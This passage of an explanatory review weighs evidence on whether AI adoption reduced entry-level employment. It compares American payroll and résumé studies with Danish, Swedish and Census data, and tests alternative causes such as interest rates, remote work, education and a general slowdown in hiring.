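Their reasoning depends on the cost of layoffs. A firm with ten juniors that expects to need only eight in two years can keep hiring and dismiss two people later, or it can leave two vacancies unfilled now. If dismissals are expensive, leaving the vacancies unfilled is better even while there is still work for ten. Mentions of AI on companies' earnings calls tripled by the second quarter of 2023, and a few well-known companies publicly linked hiring decisions to AI that year. The economists say they can't test the idea directly.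 They add that the decline may be temporary if firms overestimated what AI would soon do.

Anticipation fits badly with the event study, although it is plausible. If firms cut junior hiring in 2023 and advertised for a specialist a year later, junior employment should have fallen before the advertisement, but the event study finds no such fall. If instead the decline starts only after a firm advertises, it is hard to explain how junior employment across all adopting firms was already down 9% by mid-2024, when roughly a third of them had yet to advertise. The two designs produce similar percentages but different timing for the decline.

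### From firms to the whole economy

Junior employment can decline at adopting firms relative to other firms without declining nationally. Juniors whom the adopters didn't hire may have found work at the other firms, which would widen the gap between the two groups. AI could also have changed hiring at every firm, and a comparison between firms wouldn't detect a change they all shared.

Even if the estimated 9% fall in junior employment at adopting firms is accurate, the direct effect is small. These firms have 16% of employment in the sample and a smaller share of the junior jobs, so the fall would reduce total junior employment by a little over 1%.

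### Comparison with the ADP study

| | ADP payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Résumés (Hosseini and Lichtinger) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Workers aged 22 to 25 | The two lowest ranks, at any age |
| What is compared | More and less exposed occupations | Adopting and other firms |
| Measure of AI | Exposure score for the occupation | At least one advertisement for an AI specialist |
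| Period of the estimate | November 2022 to June 2026 | Late 2022 to mid-2024 |
| Size of the decline | 19% | About 9% |
| Experienced or senior workers | No comparable gap | No break in trend |
| Source of the decline | Less hiring | Less hiring |

The two studies agree on the direction of the change, on which workers were unaffected and on the role of hiring, but they address different questions, so neither replicates the other. The ADP result could hold even if AI adoption had no effect on which firms cut back, and the résumé result could hold even if the workers affected were in their thirties. The sizes of the two effects also can't be compared.

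The agreement is still some evidence that the pattern is real, since payrolls and LinkedIn profiles are unlikely to share the same errors. But both results could reflect a cause other than AI, such as a slump in white-collar hiring that hit entry-level jobs hardest. Lambert and Schindler, who also use Revelio data, attribute much of the link between AI exposure and employment to remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't is a promising way to identify its effects. They warn that firms choose whether to adopt it, that adoption is hard to measure, and that anticipation and effects on other firms can distort the results.

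### A different result in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, provides the strongest evidence against an effect of adoption. It measures adoption by surveying workers rather than inferring it from job advertisements. The late-2024 survey covered 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and accounting. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of jobs, hours and earnings through December 2024.

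About 43% of the employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared these workplaces with the others before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no difference in total hours, hiring or separations. They can rule out a change in hours of more than 2%. Using chatbots didn't change workers' earnings.

Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, much as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. The early-career share of employment started at about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The economists calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that drop. A 9% fall in early-career employment at adopting workplaces would have lowered the share there by about 0.7 points, twice the largest effect consistent with their estimates.

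The simplest explanation for the different results is that the studies measure different kinds of adoption. The Danish study looks at workplaces that encourage people to use chatbots, which is inexpensive and common, while the résumé study looks at the few firms that advertise for someone to build AI into their operations. But the Danish result was the same at workplaces that also bought their own chatbot and trained staff to use it. Most chatbot users in the Danish study said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why employers didn't need fewer people.

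The Danish comparison group also included many AI users. Even where employers took no initiative, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, though only 7% did so daily. That would make any effect harder to detect. An effect would also be harder to detect if employers that hadn't adopted AI were cutting junior hiring in anticipation of it, a possibility that Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. The length of the study is a less convincing explanation, because the American decline was already about 9% by mid-2024.

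The American estimate may also reflect the kind of firm that advertises for AI specialists. In Denmark, characteristics such as size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement among workplaces employing people in the same occupation. Adopting workplaces were therefore much more similar to other workplaces than in the résumé study, which makes the Danish comparison a more convincing test of what adoption does. But it can't show what a more thorough reorganization around AI would do.

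### Measuring adoption by spending

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) also used Revelio's workforce data but reached the opposite result from Hosseini and Lichtinger. They measured adoption with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among 21,559 firms, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased entry-level employment by 12% and total employment by about 10% over the next two years, relative to similar firms that adopted later. Adopters that spent less showed no significant change.

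Ramp and Revelio employ the three economists, and Ramp's customers are not typical American firms. Adopters in the sample were growing faster than other firms before they started paying for AI. Kharazian and colleagues compare them with later adopters to reduce this problem, but a firm that is about to expand may also spend more on software. These results are weak evidence that AI creates entry-level jobs. Both studies define entry-level work by the same two Revelio ranks, so the results do show how much the résumé finding depends on which firms count as adopters.

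## Whether the decline is national and whether AI is the cause

Neither ADP's payrolls nor Revelio's résumés represent the whole American workforce, so the decline in entry-level employment could be much smaller nationally than in either study. The ACS is better suited to checking this than the CPS because it is far larger. The CPS includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month.

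### A much smaller gap in the national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's payroll records with the American Community Survey (ACS). In the ACS, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the fifth least exposed. In ADP's records, averaged by year to match the survey, the gap was 13.2 points. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less growth in the most exposed occupations to 1.1 points more, so it includes zero but nothing close to ADP's figure. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in ADP's sample, barely changes the result.

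This is strong evidence against treating the ADP figure as a national one. But a breakdown by sector shows that results from the two sources are very close for office work. A negative gap means employment grew more slowly in the most exposed jobs.

| Sector | Gap in ACS (points) | Gap in ADP (points) | Share of young workers in ACS | Share of young workers in ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3* | −23.1 | 22% | 34% |
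| Goods-producing industries | +5.7 | −3.7 | 20% | 23% |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 | 21% | 18% |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5* | −7.4 | 24% | 16% |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 | 14% | 10% |

*The 95% confidence interval excludes zero (ACS only).*

ADP's sample has too many workers in the first sector and too few in education, health and public administration, which explains some of the discrepancy. The sector mix can't explain all of it, because the gap is more negative in ADP's data in every sector. The two sources disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment falling 12% in the least exposed jobs and rising 13% in the most exposed, while ADP's records show growth in both groups.

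Some of that may come from the survey's weights. Each ACS respondent represents a number of similar people, and the Census Bureau sets these weights so that the totals match its population estimates. It substantially revised the estimates for 2024, mainly because it had improved its method for counting immigration. Suppose 100 young cooks answer in each year, each representing 100 people in 2022 but 95 in 2024. The survey would then show a 5% fall in employment even if the actual number of employed young cooks had not changed. The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages across these years where possible, rather than totals, but the ADP study measures changes in total employment.

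The revision mostly affected people other than the householder, such as adult children and roommates. They make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed, so the new weights probably understate growth in less exposed jobs. When the economists counted respondents without weighting them, the overall gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, and the odd result in education, health and public administration shrank by about half.

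Raw counts depend on who answers the survey. Even if they are accurate, using them removes only about 2 of the 11 points of difference between the ACS and ADP for full-time employees, and the rest is unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire found similar work at firms outside the sample. The survey data also end in 2024, and ADP's gap has since grown to about 20 points. Through 2024, at least, the national decline was probably much smaller than ADP's, and mostly in office industries.

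### Evidence from government records

Government employment records give more support to a national decline. The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used records that link workers to their employers to follow 22-to-24-year-olds by industry and state. In the 20% of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of these young workers fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments. Their employment was stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, and the link between exposure and lost employment appeared in most sectors of the economy.

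These records avoid an unrepresentative set of firms, but they classify people by industry, not occupation, so a young security guard at a bank counts as exposed and a young programmer at a supermarket chain may not. The 12% figure therefore can't confirm the size of ADP's estimate, but it makes a decline limited to ADP's clients unlikely.

Sweden has records of occupation and employer for its entire workforce. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare more and less exposed jobs within the same employer in the same month. By early 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations. The decline was 4.9% for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose 1.3%.

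This is the same kind of within-firm estimate that weakened in the latest ADP revision, so finding it in complete national data is useful. The estimate has two weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends before ChatGPT, although for the youngest workers exposed jobs had been gaining. Swedish law also makes it easier to dismiss recent hires than long-serving staff, which could produce an age pattern without AI. Lodefalk and colleagues report that a Finnish study with the same design found no effect.

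### Interest rates

A national decline could still have a cause other than AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, argue that the timing points to the Federal Reserve. In their data on 238 million US job postings, postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began its fastest series of interest rate increases in forty years. Those postings fell sharply for the rest of that year, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of November.

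Businesses had little time to respond to ChatGPT before employment fell. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers in the first ADP paper had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. About 38% of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

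A hiring freeze at all ages could also look like a decline among the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, its 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Workers also age out of older groups, but younger colleagues replace them. Consistent with this, postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

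Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with a measure of how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Young workers' employment growth was 17.9 points lower in the quintile most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, and accounting for interest rates changed that gap to 17.8. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction. It could easily miss a software company that stopped hiring when raising money from investors became more expensive.

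In a direct test, Tucker found that industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes. Such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025, but not the abrupt fall in hiring.

Sweden's central bank raised rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Lodefalk and colleagues could look for a separate change at each date. Across 4.6 million job advertisements, postings in the most exposed occupations fell about 12% relative to others after the rate increase and a further 6% after ChatGPT, but the second fall was not statistically significant. With the Eloundou exposure scores, more of the change came after ChatGPT. The Swedish postings therefore mostly support Iscenko and Curto Millet, although Swedish employment records show young workers losing ground within individual employers, mainly from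 2024. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that employers may post as many vacancies as before but fill fewer of them with juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the ADP gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is not decisive, because if firms cut graduate hiring in 2022 and never restored it, the 22-to-25 group would keep shrinking for about four years, until everyone hired before the cut had turned 26. Anyone who attributes the decline to interest rates alone would still need to explain why hiring stayed low after rates began to fall. Rates probably caused some of the early decline but are a poor explanation for all of it.

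### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the AI explanation. It argues that studies of AI exposure have been picking up the effects of working from home. Firms hire beginners partly for the experienced workers they will become. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so hiring them becomes a worse investment. The paper cites research which found that sitting near colleagues increased the feedback software engineers received by 18%.

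Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If remote work reduced junior hiring and a study measured only AI exposure, AI would appear to be responsible.

Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires from Revelio and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher in either exposure. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also compared firms with similar mixes of occupations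 and found that juniors later made up a smaller share of hires at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. They couldn't run the same test for AI because they had no equally broad measure of which firms used it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the main test on ADP's records and got the opposite result. When they tested AI exposure alone, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a fall of 1.06 points in the young share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. When they included remote work, the fall grew to 1.52 points, and remote work was associated with a slight rise in the young share. The gap in their separate employment estimate also remained after they accounted for remote work, shrinking from 17.9 points to 15.2.

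The ADP test measures change from 2019, which is a problem because that seems to have been an unusually good year for young people in exposed occupations. In the version with both exposures, the AI estimate for 2018 is 0.59 points below 2019, about as low as in 2022. Measured from 2018, the fall by 2025 would be closer to 0.9 points.

The two teams also define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's ranks, while the ADP test uses age. Either this or the difference in samples could explain why their results conflict, and running both definitions on the same data would help show which does. Jobs that people can't do from home already provide some evidence on the role of remote work. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but rarely work remotely. In ADP's records, young workers' employment in such jobs still grew more slowly where exposure to AI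 was higher. In Sweden, only occupations unsuited to remote work had the extra fall in postings after ChatGPT's release. Remote work may well have reduced junior hiring, but it can't easily explain these results.

Remote work and AI may not be separate causes. David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. If he is right, some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work would have come through AI.

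### Education

Education reduces Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate more than any other factor they tested. When they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles falls from 18 points to 9. In the panel of firms that begins in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

This could mean that the estimated effect of AI exposure partly reflects something else that happened to graduates. For example, pandemic disruption may have left recent graduates less prepared, and employers might then have hired fewer of them for all graduate jobs. Those jobs are also the ones exposed to AI, so the drop in hiring would look like an effect of AI in a study that didn't account for education. Education would then be a confounder, and the smaller estimate would be the better one.

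But AI may also reduce hiring because it can do the textbook work that graduates learned at college. If employers need fewer junior accountants and analysts for this reason, comparing accountants only with people in other graduate jobs would hide the loss they share with the analysts. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's real effect, and the larger estimate would be better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

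The data aren't enough to tell which is right, partly because few occupations allow a clean comparison. College graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed quintile. The 9-point estimate is therefore imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a gap of about 19 points to a slight advantage for exposed jobs.

Separating graduate from non-graduate jobs gives some support to both sides. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure to AI made little difference, as one would expect from a general slump in graduate hiring. But a problem confined to graduates can't explain the results in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees. There, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and a similar split appeared among workers up to age 30.

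### Trends before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a 2026 paper by Frank and four co-authors, argues that something other than generative AI must have started the decline in exposed jobs, because it began before ChatGPT's release. ADP's records show a similar pattern. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when restaurants closed but office staff could keep working. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points.

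Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide that fall into two parts. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, returning exposed jobs to roughly their earlier position by November 2022. The other 17 points took them below it. They argue that a return to normal would have stopped at that earlier position, but the decline continued for more than three years.

That is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection. In a more complicated version, firms that hired too many graduates in 2021 could have skipped the next few classes. As the 2021 hires turned 26, the number of younger workers would drop below its usual level even though the firms had the staff they wanted. By 2026, however, nearly all of those hires would have left the age group and recruitment should have recovered, but the gap was still widening in June. The "normal" level is also based on only 2018 and 2019.

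Tucker also found some evidence that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, but hiring of early-career workers dropped suddenly when ChatGPT came out, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. The timing of that drop is hard to reconcile with the other studies. In Sweden the decline accelerated only in 2024, and in ADP's records it became significant that year under the strictest controls. A decline that builds up from 2024 fits the gradual spread of AI much better than a drop in the first months, which looks more like the effect of interest rates or of employers anticipating AI than of AI doing the work.

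### A general slowdown in hiring

The remaining explanation is that employers are hiring fewer people of all kinds. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the share of jobs employers fill with new hires each month fell from 4.1% to 3.3% between early 2023 and early 2026, to about its level in 2013 and 2014. Workers are also quitting less, which leaves fewer vacancies. Beginners are hurt most because they don't already have a job to keep. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, make a similar argument and describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market.

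In a companion article, EPI compared young graduates with young people without degrees. Graduates' occupations are much more exposed to AI, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the main problem for young workers, unemployment should have risen more among graduates.

This account convincingly explains why young people in general are struggling, but it explains less well why exposed and unexposed jobs differ. EPI found that hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, and less than average in the industries where young graduates tend to work. On that evidence, a general slowdown should have hurt young waiters at least as much as young programmers, but in ADP's records young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs and shrank in exposed ones. The slowdown could still hit exposed jobs harder because people enter them later,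 but the ADP economists found a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, and the Burning Glass Institute. The report puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, and they name AI as a possible cause alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

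The 1.5 million figure covers workers of all ages and depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect on beginners. A more relevant finding in the report is that, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it was virtually unchanged in the broader economy. One would expect this if AI were reducing demand for beginners, but many of those industries also went through the remote-work shift and the hiring boom.
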